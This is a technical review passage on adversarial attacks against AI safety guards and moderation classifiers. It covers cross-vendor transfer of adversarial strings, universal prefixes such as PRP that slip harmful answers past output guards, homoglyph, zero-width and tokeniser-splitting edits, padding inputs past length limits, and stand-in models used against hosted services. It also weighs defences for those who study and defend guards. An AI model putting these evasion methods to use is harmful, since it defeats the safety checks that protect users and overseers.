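A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so a different guard could flag up to about 71% as many prompts as the candidate without being mistaken for it. Squaring also makes small rates look smaller. The prompts for WildGuard scored at most 0.05 on services without it, but those services could still have refused them at up to about 22% of WildGuard's own rate.

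When Yang and colleagues removed L3 from the search for Llama Guard 3, that guard flagged all the prompts, and WildGuard, which comes from a different vendor, also flagged 86% of them. By the formula above, WildGuard's match score would be about 0.77, so AP-Test would wrongly report Llama Guard 3 when only WildGuard was running. With L3 in place, WildGuard's refusal rate fell as the search continued, while Llama Guard 3's rose. The search could evidently exploit either weaknesses the two guards share or weaknesses specific to Llama Guard 3, and L3 steered it away from the shared ones.

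The harmless question also lowers the flag rates. Llama Guard 3 flagged 92% of its prompts without the question and 66% with it. Three other guards flagged between 78% and 98% without it and at most 4% each with it.

A transfer rate therefore depends on the search as well as on the pair of guards. An attacker who wants a string to affect only one guard can add a term for that to the search objective, and a low rate from such a search is weak evidence about what an attacker who wants strings to transfer could achieve. The 86% figure comes from one pair of guards, so it shows that high transfer between vendors is possible, but not that it is typical.

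These are also false-alarm rates, so the 86% isn't a bypass rate. A search can cause false alarms by adding tokens that many guards associate with harm, but a string that hides a harmful request has to outweigh the harmful wording that every guard still receives. Strings that hide harmful requests may therefore transfer less well.

AP-Test is still useful to an attacker trying to evade a guard, because an attacker who learns that a service runs a particular open guard can download it and repeat the search with white-box access. Adding a second guard didn't prevent AP-Test from identifying the first. Yang and colleagues tested 36 services, covering every combination of five guards, or none, at the input and at the output, and accuracy was still 1.00. They didn't try to identify hosted moderation services or rule-based filters, and they describe identifying a fully closed guard as a harder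 problem.

### Guards with a common ancestor

The two Aegis guards are an exception to the specificity of AP-Test's prompts. NVIDIA made both by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama Guard, and the prompts for Llama Guard worked on them almost as well as on the original. Yang and colleagues count this as a success, because their method is meant to detect a guard's derivatives too. For deployers, it is a warning that prompts can transfer between guards from different vendors.

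Zhang and colleagues optimised strings against Llama Guard 3 without a term for specificity, then tested them on four other models. The table compares their results with AP-Test's, using the flagging rate on each target divided by the rate on the source. For AP-Test, calculating this ratio means undoing the square in the match score.

| Strings tuned on | Tried on | Relation to the source | Rate relative to the source |
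|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AegisDefensive | Fine-tuned from it by NVIDIA | 100% |
| Llama Guard | AegisPermissive | Fine-tuned from it by NVIDIA | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Same vendor, related base model | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Vicuna 7B | Chat model based on Llama 2 | 55% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Same vendor, related base model | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard | Same vendor, older base model | 28% |
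| WildGuard | Each of nine other guards | Mostly other vendors | 22% or less |
| Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | Unrelated general-purpose model | 1% |

The four rows with Llama Guard 3 as the source come from Zhang and colleagues, who conclude that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures or training data. The other rows come from AP-Test's input tests.

Vicuna doesn't fit this explanation as well. It and the first Llama Guard both derive from Llama 2, yet the strings worked about twice as often on Vicuna. One likely reason is that Vicuna is easier to fool. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each model directly and inserted the string at a random point in the request, they succeeded 94.3% of the time on Vicuna and 53.5% on Llama Guard. Similarly, GPT-4o's 1% partly reflects its general resistance to this kind of attack, since even a search that queried it directly succeeded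 at most 15.5% of the time.

Many pairs of guards share a base model without one being derived from the other, as NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and Llama Guard 3 do. The table has no such pair from different vendors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that sharing a component isn't enough for strong transfer. In its image experiments, attacks made for one system were tried unchanged on another that shared some components but had a different image encoder or a different filter for removing adversarial noise. Transfer became stronger only when the differing components were sensitive to the same changes. By analogy, an attack could fail to transfer between two guards built on Llama 3.1 if fine-tuning changed what they respond to.

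### Small toxicity classifiers as the source

The test by Furniturewala and Zubiaga comes closer to evasion, because many of the texts were toxic and had been altered to look harmless. Their source models, BERT and RoBERTa, have 110 and 125 million parameters, while the target, Llama Guard 2, has 8 billion. The attack shifts a text's embeddings, up to a fixed distance, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It then replaces tokens with real ones near the new positions, using BERT to find words that fit the sentence.

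On both datasets, texts that had fooled BERT transferred to Llama Guard 2 more often than texts that had fooled RoBERTa. Overall rates were much lower on Jigsaw, at 2% to 3%, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute to the guard's policy, which covers hate but not general rudeness.

That explanation accounts for less of the gap for toxic texts alone, where transfer on Jigsaw was 26.3% from BERT and 18.9% from RoBERTa. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before the attack, so these percentages must be shares of the comments it had recognised. They are therefore close to transfer rates over flagged items, and roughly ten times the overall figures. But the rates are very uncertain, because the attacked set contained only 583 toxic comments, of which Llama Guard 2 recognised at most about 38.

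Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, one at a time to see which ones the attacks exploit. In the classifiers trained on Jigsaw, the head that contributed most to ordinary classification was also the most responsible for the attack's success. But when they attacked Llama Guard 2 directly on ToxiGen, none of the ten heads that mattered most for ordinary texts was among the ten most responsible for the attack's success. The ten that mattered most for ordinary texts were in layers 7 to 14, while four of the five most responsible for the attack's success were in the first two layers. Switching off the head most responsible for the attack's success raised accuracy on attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%.

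The transfer rates don't fit a reading of this result as support for both theories. On that reading, an attack that works through the same head as ordinary classification would exploit predictive features, while one that works through separate heads would more likely reflect an error of that particular model. But the small classifiers trained on ToxiGen also had largely separate heads for the two roles, and attacks on them transferred better than attacks on the Jigsaw classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't try texts tuned on Llama Guard 2 against other guards, which would have been a more direct test.

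### Image guards and their encoders

Attacks were most guard-specific in the image-guard matrix that Shi and colleagues published in August 2026, where fewer than 4% transferred between any two guards. Images made for Llama Guard 3 Vision worked 0.9% of the time on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard. Unlike AP-Test, the search used to make the images had no term to protect other guards.

Shi and colleagues' explanation, that the guards use different vision encoders, is plausible given how the method works. A vision encoder converts an image into the numbers that the rest of the guard processes. One part of the loss favours images whose numbers resemble those of a collection of unsafe images, and the other favours an "unsafe" verdict. Both depend on the source guard's encoder. A different encoder converts the same pixels into different numbers, which may no longer resemble those of the unsafe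 images.

Two further details support this explanation. Altered images didn't transfer between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, even though the two guards come from the same project and have similar architectures. The altered images could also survive some changes. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision with a smaller alteration, success fell only from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, and to 61.4% after smoothing. However, Shi and colleagues haven't isolated the cause, because they didn't swap encoders while keeping the rest of a guard fixed.

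The result may not apply to text guards. A change to an image that is too faint for a person to see can exploit details that only one encoder detects. A text string consists of tokens that occur in every guard's training data, often with similar associations, so a search can exploit more of what the guards have in common. WildGuard's 86% without L3 is consistent with this.

### The missing matrix for text guards

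Researchers do not appear to have published a matrix of results for strings tuned on text guards from several vendors and each tested on all the other guards. Zhang and colleagues report one row of such a matrix, for strings tuned on Llama Guard 3, but their only targets from outside Meta are Vicuna and GPT-4o. AP-Test covers four source guards and ten targets, but its search deliberately suppresses transfer. The matrix by Alotaibi and Ahmed includes only one guard model. Researchers have therefore not yet measured how likely a string that hides harmful text from one vendor's guard is to also hide it from an unrelated vendor's guard.

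The evidence on whether attack methods transfer is much clearer. With white-box access, Zhang and colleagues' search for strings that trigger false alarms succeeded on 96.3% to 98.8% of requests across three generations of Llama Guard, and Shi and colleagues' search worked against all four image guards. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack, designed for small classifiers, also worked on Llama Guard 2 after they adapted it to the guard's first output token.

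## Universal strings that flip many verdicts

A universal attack uses one string to change a guard's verdict on many different inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to rerun the search for every harmful text. When researchers call a string universal or transferable, they may mean that it works on new inputs to the same guard, on new tasks given to the same model, or on another guard. Only the last is transfer between vendors. The first two don't imply it, because a string could exploit a peculiarity of one model that takes effect whatever text surrounds it.

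### A prefix that makes any answer look harmless

An early universal attack on guards came from Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, who targeted output guards. An attacker can't edit the text that an output guard reads, because the chat model writes it. PRP therefore has two steps. The first finds a prefix δ that makes the guard judge any harmful answer r to be harmless:

maximise over δ: the average of P("No" | δ + r) over many harmful answers r

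The guard has to say whether the text contains harmful content, so the attacker wants it to answer "No." Mangaokar and colleagues tuned each prefix on 20 harmful answers. They used a gradient-guided search when they had access to the guard's weights and random replacements when they had access only to its output probabilities. The random replacements worked about as well.

The second step makes the chat model write the prefix at the start of its answer. The attacker places up to ten example exchanges before the harmful request. Each example pairs a harmless question with an answer that begins with the prefix, and the chat model tends to continue the pattern. Longer prefixes worked against the guard more often, but the chat model copied them less reliably. The best length was about 15 to 20 tokens.

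Llama Guard was the only purpose-built guard in these experiments. Mangaokar and colleagues paired it with three chat models that answer most harmful requests. Before the attack, 27% to 48% of harmful prompts produced an answer that Llama Guard let through. Prefixes tuned on Llama Guard itself raised this to between 82% and 93%, which measures success on new inputs to the same guard.

The transfer test used prefixes tuned on small versions of the chat models Vicuna and Guanaco against three guards treated as inaccessible: Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, all prompted to act as guards. With the same three chat models as before, 53% to 66% of prompts got an answer past Llama 2 70B, 80% to 85% past GPT-3.5 and 59% to 67% past Gemini Pro. Without PRP, at most 19% got past any of the guards. Prefixes tuned directly on Llama 2 70B had reached 77% to 98%, so the transferred prefixes kept most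 of their effect.

These are success rates for the whole system, but we can use them to roughly estimate the transfer rate over flagged prompts. Mistral-7B, one of the chat models, answered 99% of the prompts without a guard, and 13% got past GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 must have blocked about 86%. Under attack, 80% got through. Even if these included every prompt that GPT-3.5 hadn't originally blocked, at least 77% of the blocked ones also got through. The same calculation gives at least 63% for Llama 2 70B and 57% for Gemini Pro.

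Two details make these estimates less certain. First, the example exchanges also changed the chat models' answers, and one model answered more prompts under attack than it had with no guard. Second, Mangaokar and colleagues counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, so a vague answer that a guard was right to pass could count as a successful attack.

The result still shows that one prefix can fool models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. But all three were general chat models from early 2024 or before, and they received the same question and chose between the same two answers. Purpose-built guards from different vendors usually have different templates and verdict words. Mangaokar and colleagues didn't test any other guard with the prefixes tuned on Llama Guard, or Llama Guard with the transferred prefixes.

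### Unbalanced training data as a cause

One explanation for universal strings is an imbalance in guards' training data. Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *EchoGram*, point out that developers often take harmless examples from the data used to train chat models, and malicious ones from prompt-injection contests and jailbreak collections. These sources differ in many ways that have nothing to do with harm. If a phrase is common in one and rare in the other, a guard can learn to treat it as evidence that a prompt is harmless or malicious.

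Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples, and a phrase occurs in 50 of the harmless ones and one of the malicious ones. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from separate phrases would count this phrase as ln 50, or about 3.9, in favour of "harmless". If the rest of the text favoured "malicious" by 2, adding the phrase would reverse the verdict. Real guards combine evidence in more complicated ways, but the example shows how a phrase with no relevant meaning could change the verdicts on many inputs.

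EchoGram has two ways to find strings that flip a guard's verdict. An attacker who suspects that a vendor used certain public datasets can compare how often phrases occur in them. An attacker who has the guard can instead append each token in its vocabulary to a prompt the guard barely flags, and keep the tokens that change the verdict. Either way, the attacker then scores the candidates on 100 prompts, and can join several weak strings into a stronger one.

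Schulz and Yeung work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, and their article relies on selected examples and gives no overall flip rates. They show strings that fooled an older HiddenLayer classifier, an unnamed commercial detector and the smallest Qwen3Guard. They argue that an attacker could reuse one string on many platforms because vendors train their guards in similar ways, but they don't report testing any one string on guards from different vendors. The only string they show working on two guards is a combination of tokens found on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that also changed verdicts on the 4-billion version. Both guards come from Alibaba and presumably learned from the same data, but they also share a vocabulary and a family of base models, which could also explain the transfer.

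Later work supports part of the explanation. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors from different vendors on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, then removed those words and repeated the test.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, with the words | Flagged after removing the words |
|---|---|---|
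| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

All five flagged fewer prompts without the words, so they seem to share some cues. But the drop was 30 percentage points for ProtectAI's detector and less than one for Deepset's, which flagged nearly all these prompts either way. Li, Yu and colleagues also report that Lakera Guard's flag rate was 49 points higher on these prompts than on ordinary harmless ones. Removing the words lowered the rate by only 11 points, so most of that gap must come from other features of the prompts.

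The same paper shows that similar training doesn't always produce the same cues. SecAlign and StruQ both fine-tune chat models to resist prompt injection. StruQ increased refusals on the 113 prompts for both models tested, from 8 to 14 for Llama 3 and from 3 to 17 for Mistral. SecAlign increased them from 8 to 18 for Llama 3 but reduced them from 3 to 0 for Mistral. Two vendors could therefore train on the same public attacks and still produce guards that respond to different strings.

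These tests concern false alarms caused by suspicious-looking words, whereas most of EchoGram's examples make a detector miss an attack. The tests also don't compare each detector's errors with how often the words occur in its training data. The detectors clearly rely on surface cues, and training-data imbalance is a plausible cause of universal strings, but nobody has yet shown that this imbalance makes strings transfer between vendors.

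### Strings that block harmless requests

The strongest universal strings against guards cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tuned short strings on Llama Guard 3 that made it block over 97% of harmless requests. The strings worked on general questions, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. They were tested on requests that had not been used for tuning. A string tuned on all these subjects worked almost exactly as well as one tuned on a single subject.

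However, the same strings, unchanged, worked on only about two-thirds of requests to the earlier Llama Guard 2 and failed on most requests to the first Llama Guard. Strings tuned on each of those guards worked nearly every time. A string can therefore be universal on one guard and still transfer poorly to an older guard from the same vendor.

An attacker doesn't need the guard's weights to find strings like these. A search that only swapped, deleted and reordered words reached 85.1% on Llama Guard 3 with strings of about 12 characters, though it was helped by choosing replacements from words that had often appeared in the white-box results. The white-box strings worked best on short requests, where they make up more of the text. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences, which weakened the attack but reduced the share of truly harmful requests caught to below 30%.

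### One suffix for several tasks on one model

Jev, the typed decision model from TypeSafe AI, can perform many tasks because the developer's question defines the task. An ordinary guard's task is largely fixed, so most guard experiments don't measure whether the same string works across several tasks. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) looked for strings that do this on Jev, using only the probabilities it returns.

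The search keeps the 16 best suffixes in each round and makes 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, replacing or rearranging words. To find a universal suffix, it scores each candidate by its average effect on ten documents. A suffix can have at most 32 tokens and can't mention the subject of the question. If the question is whether a news item is about sport, for example, the suffix can't contain words such as "team" or "league". This keeps the correct answer the same, so a changed answer is an error.

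Liu and colleagues tuned one suffix for each of nine sets of documents, including news items, patents and court decisions. On documents not used in the search, the suffixes turned a correct "yes" into "no" in 114 of 264 cases (43%), while a neutral note of a few words changed none. Success ranged from 10% on news items to 67% on patents. The nine searches cost about $27 in total.

They then tried each suffix on the other eight sets, where Jev had to answer a different question. The best one, tuned on full scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other sets, but only 50% of new papers from its own set. The full papers were much longer than the documents in those five sets, so a suffix strong enough to affect them may have affected shorter texts more easily. Length can't be the whole reason, because two other sets of short texts were less affected. Over all 72 combinations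 of a suffix and another set, the average was much lower, at 18%.

Jev also judges the safety of AI agents' actions, a task closer to a guard's. On one benchmark, a universal suffix made Jev call 9 of 30 unsafe records safe. On another, the suffix tuned for that benchmark succeeded on only 1 of 30.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Jev was following the suffixes as instructions. None of the nine suffixes contains an instruction to give a particular label, and most resemble a second question about whether the negative answer is right. Shuffling the words removed the effect completely, and replacing the negative word with its opposite left the effect in only 3% of documents. Telling Jev in the developer's question not to follow instructions in the text raised the total number of flips from 122 to 155 of 264. This warning contained words such as "question" and "label", which seem to have completed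 the pattern in some of the suffixes. Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev reacts to a surface pattern, much as EchoGram's explanation would predict, although they have no access to Jev's training data.

All these results come from one model, and a further test suggests that many of the suffixes would fail on another vendor's guard. Jev can answer the same question either with a probability of "yes" or by choosing between named options. Liu and colleagues tuned the nine suffixes on the yes/no format. When they switched to the choice format, the five suffixes that most closely resembled a question about the answer flipped none of 150 documents. A string that stops working when the same model gets the same question in another format may well fail on a different model with a different template. But some strings work in both formats. On a set of very short texts, a suffix tuned on the choice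 format flipped 83% of choices and 80% of yes/no answers.

### Attacks carried between Jev and other models

Other studies from September and October 2026 did test transfer between models, with Jev as the source or the target. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned a universal suffix on a stand-in model, the open chat model Qwen1.5-7B, without querying Jev. A language model proposed fluent suffixes, and the search kept those that most increased the stand-in's probability of the attacker's chosen answer across 500 texts. Wang and colleagues then used the suffix on Jev and on NanoJev, a separate open model, and report that manipulated inputs could steer both models' decisions. But Liu and colleagues object that the suffix states a new request from the user. If it does, the correct answer may also change, so Jev could be right to change its verdict.

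Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *DecisionRobust* by checking whether the edits changed the correct answer. They made several altered versions of each of 1,332 inputs, using Jev's scores to guide the edits, and sent the same versions to five other decision models. At least one version fooled Jev on 69.7% of the inputs it had classified correctly, and the other models on 38.9% to 51.9%. When they counted only the edits after which two other language models still gave the original answer, the rates fell to 36.6% for Jev and 12.5% to 22.5% for the others.

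The loss varied by task. When the models had to decide whether a text contained an injected instruction, the checked rate was 77.3% on Jev and 13.8% to 28.0% on the others. For identifying unsafe content, it was 25.0% on Jev and 15.0% to 36.0% on the others, so one of the other models did worse than Jev, the model the attacks came from. Lan and colleagues tailored each edit to one input and counted both missed detections and false alarms, so their figures aren't bypass rates for a universal string.

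Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found higher transfer in *JevAdvBench*, which used a wider range of attacks. They also tailored each edit to a single input and removed edits that changed the correct answer. The remaining edits flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions and 34.0% to 51.7% of those of eight open decision models. Most of these flips came from added text with a clear meaning. Adding a flawed argument for the wrong answer succeeded 77.2% of the time on Jev and 55.0% to 96.0% of the time on the open models. Changes to spelling, word choice and sentence structure together succeeded at most 12.2% of the time on any open model.

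An argument probably transfers well because its effect depends on its meaning, which any capable model can read. But some of these models may be easy to persuade. On Jev, a sample of edits succeeded 13.1% of the time on the first attempt and 43.2% after a full search. Hu and colleagues ran the search only on Jev, and without the same comparison on the open models, we can't tell how much of its benefit transferred.

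Of these studies, only the one by Li and colleagues includes purpose-built guards. It sent the same attacks to eight judges and guards. One attack, a fixed sentence presenting the text as a training example, made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged without the sentence, the largest effect in the study. The same sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag more prompt injections. The two guards had different tasks, so this isn't a direct test of transfer, but it suggests that a string that makes one guard flag less can make another flag more, even when both come from the same vendor.

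## Character edits, word substitutions and stand-in models against hosted services

Before a guard judges a text, software may replace unusual characters, splits the text into tokens, and may cut off or skip whatever exceeds a length limit. Two vendors can make the same mistake at this stage even if their models have nothing else in common, and a text that exploits it can get past both guards without any search. Character edits are practical against hosted moderation services because they don't require the model's weights or scores. Replacing the words that matter most to a guard takes more information, which an attacker can get from a stand-in model.

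### How a guard and a chat model read one string differently

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, attributes the success of character edits to a gap between what defences inspect and what the chat model can read. Detectors often handle only plain, mostly English text and are trained on few encoded or misspelt examples. Chat models can often decode, translate or reassemble the altered text.

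Some of the gap comes from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different numbers, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", so swapping one for the other in a word produces different tokens. Unicode also has zero-width characters, which are invisible but still take up a position in the string.

Normalisation converts variants of a character to one form. The standard procedures turn full-width letters into ordinary ones, but they don't change the Cyrillic "а" because it is a separate letter in Unicode. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, therefore first replaces look-alikes using a special table, then applies standard normalisation, and then deletes invisible formatting characters. A vendor who applies only the standard procedure may wrongly believe that it handles look-alikes.

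Tokenisation can cause errors even when every character is ordinary. A space or symbol inside a familiar word splits it into fragments, whose embeddings differ from that of the whole word. *Emoji Attack* (2024), which targets models acting as judges, calls the resulting change in how a model interprets the text "token segmentation bias". A guard with 86 million parameters may fail to recognise the word from its fragments, while a chat model thousands of times larger reconstructs it.

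Suppose two vendors use different base models and training data, but neither removes zero-width characters. An attacker who inserts these characters gives both guards token sequences that rarely occurred in training. This can weaken both guards at once, even if the attacker knows nothing about either model. The text may still not get past both, because one guard may classify unfamiliar tokens as harmless and the other as suspicious.

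### Six detectors and twelve character edits

Hackett and colleagues ran the main test of this on guards from several vendors. They chose six detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks:

| Detector | Vendor | Underlying model | What the researchers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Hidden | Labels only |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | Meta | mDeBERTa-v3 | Weights and scores |
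| Prompt Injection v1 | Protect AI | DeBERTa-v3 | Weights and scores |
| Prompt Injection v2 | Protect AI | DeBERTa-v3 | Weights and scores |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | NVIDIA | Random forest on text embeddings | Weights and scores |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | Vijil | ModernBERT | Weights and scores |

A program applied twelve kinds of character edit to 476 injections and 78 jailbreak prompts. Some edits replaced letters with homoglyphs, digits or full-width forms. Others added accents, underlines, spaces or zero-width characters, or changed the text direction. The program didn't adapt the edits to any detector, so there was no source guard, and the results directly show how far the detectors share a weakness.

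*Bypassing LLM guardrails*, a summary of the study by the security company Mindgard, reports that the edits weakened nearly all six detectors. For certain edits and types of prompt, average attack success was above 80% on some detectors, and the highest rates reached 100%. The affected detectors had different underlying models, so a defect in one base model can't explain the result. Success rates also varied by detector and edit, so a deployer can't assume that every guard fails on every edit.

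These success rates include prompts that the detector already missed. Prompt Shields missed 41% of the injections before any edit, so an 80% success rate on that service could mean that the edits worked on as few as 66% of the injections it had originally detected.

Simple edits have also been tested on images. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) applied seven ordinary transformations to images and sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial moderation services. Some unsafe images passed as safe even though they still looked much like the originals. The transformations needed neither gradients nor a stand-in model.

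### Cleaning the text first

The obvious defence against character edits is to undo them before the guard receives the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on detectors of AI-written text, which face the same edits. Its procedure deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applies standard normalisation. It exactly restored 97% of the documents that had zero-width characters added throughout. The paper concludes that high success rates for Unicode edits reflect whether the text was cleaned rather than how good the detector is.

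For a deployer with two guards, this suggests cleaning the text once, before either guard receives it, which would fix the flaw they share. Adding a second guard without cleaning the text might not fix it.

Reversing more character substitutions does not always improve results. The Unicode standard's full list of look-alikes reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the table of 47 pairs. But the full list did not restore detection, and it made four of nine detectors wrongly flag human writing more often, which the smaller table did not do with any detector. In one collection, the full list altered 15% of clean documents, five times as many as the smaller table. It would also be a problem for a service with Russian or Greek users, because it replaces letters they ordinarily use.

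*Baszta* (2026) reports a test of an actual safety classifier for Polish. Six kinds of edit changed 8.7% of its label decisions on 520 prompts. Cleaning the prompts cut this to 3.0%, and homoglyphs no longer changed any decision. But the developers wrote both the edits and the program that reversed them, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't show that cleaning protects against an adaptive attacker.

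Cleaning text can also remove signals that a guard uses. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) sent 18,373 ordinary user-written sentences to OpenAI's hosted moderation model, before and after converting them to standard spelling and wording. The verdict changed for 385 sentences, while the share flagged rose only from 7.02% to 7.63%. These figures imply that roughly 250 sentences gained a flag and 140 lost one. Some of the lost flags may have been false alarms, but a deployer who checked only the cleaned version would miss about a tenth of the sentences originally flagged.

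*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking a message both before and after cleaning, and raising an alert if cleaning removed control or formatting characters. The alert doesn't require a guard to interpret the message. *ResumeShield* (2026) used a similar approach to find instructions hidden in job applications. Its detector caught every reworded instruction concealed by methods such as zero-width characters or mixed-script words. The four it missed were in plain, visible text. An attacker could therefore evade either the wording check or the concealment check, but could evade both only by leaving the instruction visible to a human reader.

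That dilemma is weaker in a chat application, where the attacker is often the user and has no human reader to hide from. False alarms are also more likely there than in job applications, because some emoji and ordinary Persian text contain zero-width characters.

### When transfer follows the tokeniser

Text can be perfectly clean and still tokenise badly. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes an attack that adds letters to selected words so that a guard's tokeniser splits them in unusual places, while a chat model can still work out what they mean. The attack's success depended on which of three common methods the tokeniser used:

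- **Byte-pair encoding (BPE)** starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a fixed list.
- **WordPiece** works through a word from left to right, taking the longest piece in its vocabulary each time.
- **Unigram** compares whole ways of splitting the text and picks the most probable.

The attack worked on classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenisers but never on those with Unigram. Adding a letter to the start of a word can disrupt how BPE merges pieces and how WordPiece matches them, whereas Unigram can make the letter its own token and keep the rest of the word whole. Because this explanation depends on the tokeniser and not on who trained the classifier, guards from different vendors may share the weakness if they all use BPE, and guards from the same vendor may differ if their tokenisers do.

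The defence in *TokenBreak* splits the text with a Unigram tokeniser and then translates the pieces into the guard's own tokens, so a vendor can keep the existing guard.

Unigram doesn't protect against every edit, however. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 uses it, but Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, got malicious prompts past the larger version. Adding hyphens inside a few words made the guard rate one prompt 98.9% likely to be safe. A subtler method exploited the guard's normalisation, which deletes the spaces between words before the tokeniser splits the text.

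A harmless example shows the problem. Without spaces, "an ice cream" and "a nice cream" both become "anicecream". The Unigram tokeniser gives every possible split a score and keeps the highest:

score = sum of ln p(token) over all tokens in the split

If "an", "ice" and "cream" have log-probabilities of −5, −9 and −10, that split scores −24. If "a" and "nice" have −4 and −8, the split "a", "nice", "cream" scores −22, so the tokeniser chooses it even when the user typed "an ice cream". Chester put ordinary words before suspicious ones so that the end of one and the start of the next merged into a new, harmless-looking token. The chat model Qwen 2.5 uses BPE and separates words before tokenising them, so it received the suspicious words intact and interpreted the instruction correctly. Prompt Guard 2 gave that prompt an 82% chance of being safe, and a later one 99%.

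These are selected examples, and Chester found no recipe that chat models always understood. But the examples show that a fix can introduce a new flaw. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists tokenisation that resists whitespace tricks and fragmented words among the improvements over the first Prompt Guard. That improvement presumably includes deleting spaces, which makes the merged words possible.

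A second guard could help in this case if its tokeniser keeps the spaces, since it would receive the suspicious words whole. Chester didn't test such a guard. The benefit would come from the different tokeniser, which the same vendor may offer and a new vendor may not. Hyphens inside words are harder to handle because they split words for BPE tokenisers too.

Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, but the first version is still available. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026. Hackett and colleagues' results therefore remain relevant to anyone still running the first version, while Chester's apply to Prompt Guard 2.

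Tokenisation can also weaken a transferred attack. A search on a stand-in model often works directly with tokens, but a hosted service accepts only text and tokenises it again. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) explains that tokens at the edge of an adversarial suffix can merge with adjacent text, so the hosted model may receive a different sequence from the one the search found. Correcting such errors in attack software raised success rates by up to 28% on some models. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a faulty conversion to text rather than a resistant guard.

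### Short tokens and long inputs

Tokenisers have long tokens for common words, so ordinary text averages several characters per token, and text broken up to disguise it averages fewer. A defender can measure this average with any tokeniser, and *Broken-Token* (2025) uses it as a filter. The paper compared original prompts with versions encoded in five ways, including reversed text and digits in place of letters, using tokenisers from Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The averages differed clearly with all four tokenisers.

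The reported test statistics, around 500, reflect the large number of prompts as well as the size of the difference, so they don't measure how many harmless prompts a filter would block. Near-synonyms would also get past such a filter, because they are ordinary words with ordinary tokens.

Short tokens use up a guard's input limit faster. At four characters per token, a 1,600-character message takes 400 tokens and fits within Prompt Guard 2's 512-token window. If edits reduce the average to one character per token, the same message takes 1,600 tokens, and the guard may check less than a third of it unless the developer splits it into segments.

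Hosted services have quickly raised their limits on input length. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters in the company's hosted guard in May 2025. The limit for the injection and jailbreak filter rose to 10,000 tokens that July and to 65,536 in August 2026. Under the rules announced in July 2025, if a text exceeded the limit and this filter found nothing malicious, the service returned a code meaning that it had skipped detection.

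If the application treats "skipped" as "safe", an attacker can get a message past the guard by padding it beyond the length limit. Adding a second guard doesn't help against this trick if that guard also has a length limit and the application handles its skipped checks the same way. Rejecting messages that are too long, or splitting them into overlapping pieces, prevents the bypass for both guards.

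### A borrowed ranking of words

Word substitution is harder than character editing because the attacker has to know which words to change. The usual approach is to remove each word in turn and record how far the guard's score s falls:

importance of word i = s(full text) − s(text without word i)

The attacker then edits the most important words first and checks the guard's verdict after each change. Hackett and colleagues used eight published methods of this type. Some replace a word with one that a language model predicts would fit, some use near-synonyms, and some introduce misspellings.

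A service that returns only labels makes this ranking difficult to compute. Suppose a malicious prompt scores 0.98 and the threshold is 0.5. Removing one word might lower the score to 0.70 and removing another to 0.97. The first word is more important, but the attacker cannot tell because the label is "malicious" in both cases. Hiding scores is therefore a reasonable defence against an attacker who has only the hosted service.

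Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI v2, which anyone can download, as a stand-in for Azure Prompt Shields. They computed word rankings on Protect AI v2 and used them to decide which words to edit in prompts for the Microsoft service. Mindgard reports that prompts edited this way got past Prompt Shields, although the attacker never saw its scores.

Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI v2 to rank the words to edit, then used that ranking to edit prompts against Prompt Shields. They did not send Prompt Shields texts already finished on Protect AI v2, so their result isn't a transfer rate for finished text. It is closer to method transfer, with some of the preparation done on another vendor's guard. Measuring the value of the ranking requires comparing the same editing method on Prompt Shields with and without the ranking, because some edits would succeed by chance and some prompts pass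 unedited.

The ranking probably carries over because detectors of the same kind of attack respond to similar words, as a test of five detectors by Li, Yu and colleagues suggested. But two guards can treat the same words as suspicious and still classify the finished text differently. A deployer who pairs an open guard with a hosted one should expect attackers to use the open guard to study the hosted one.

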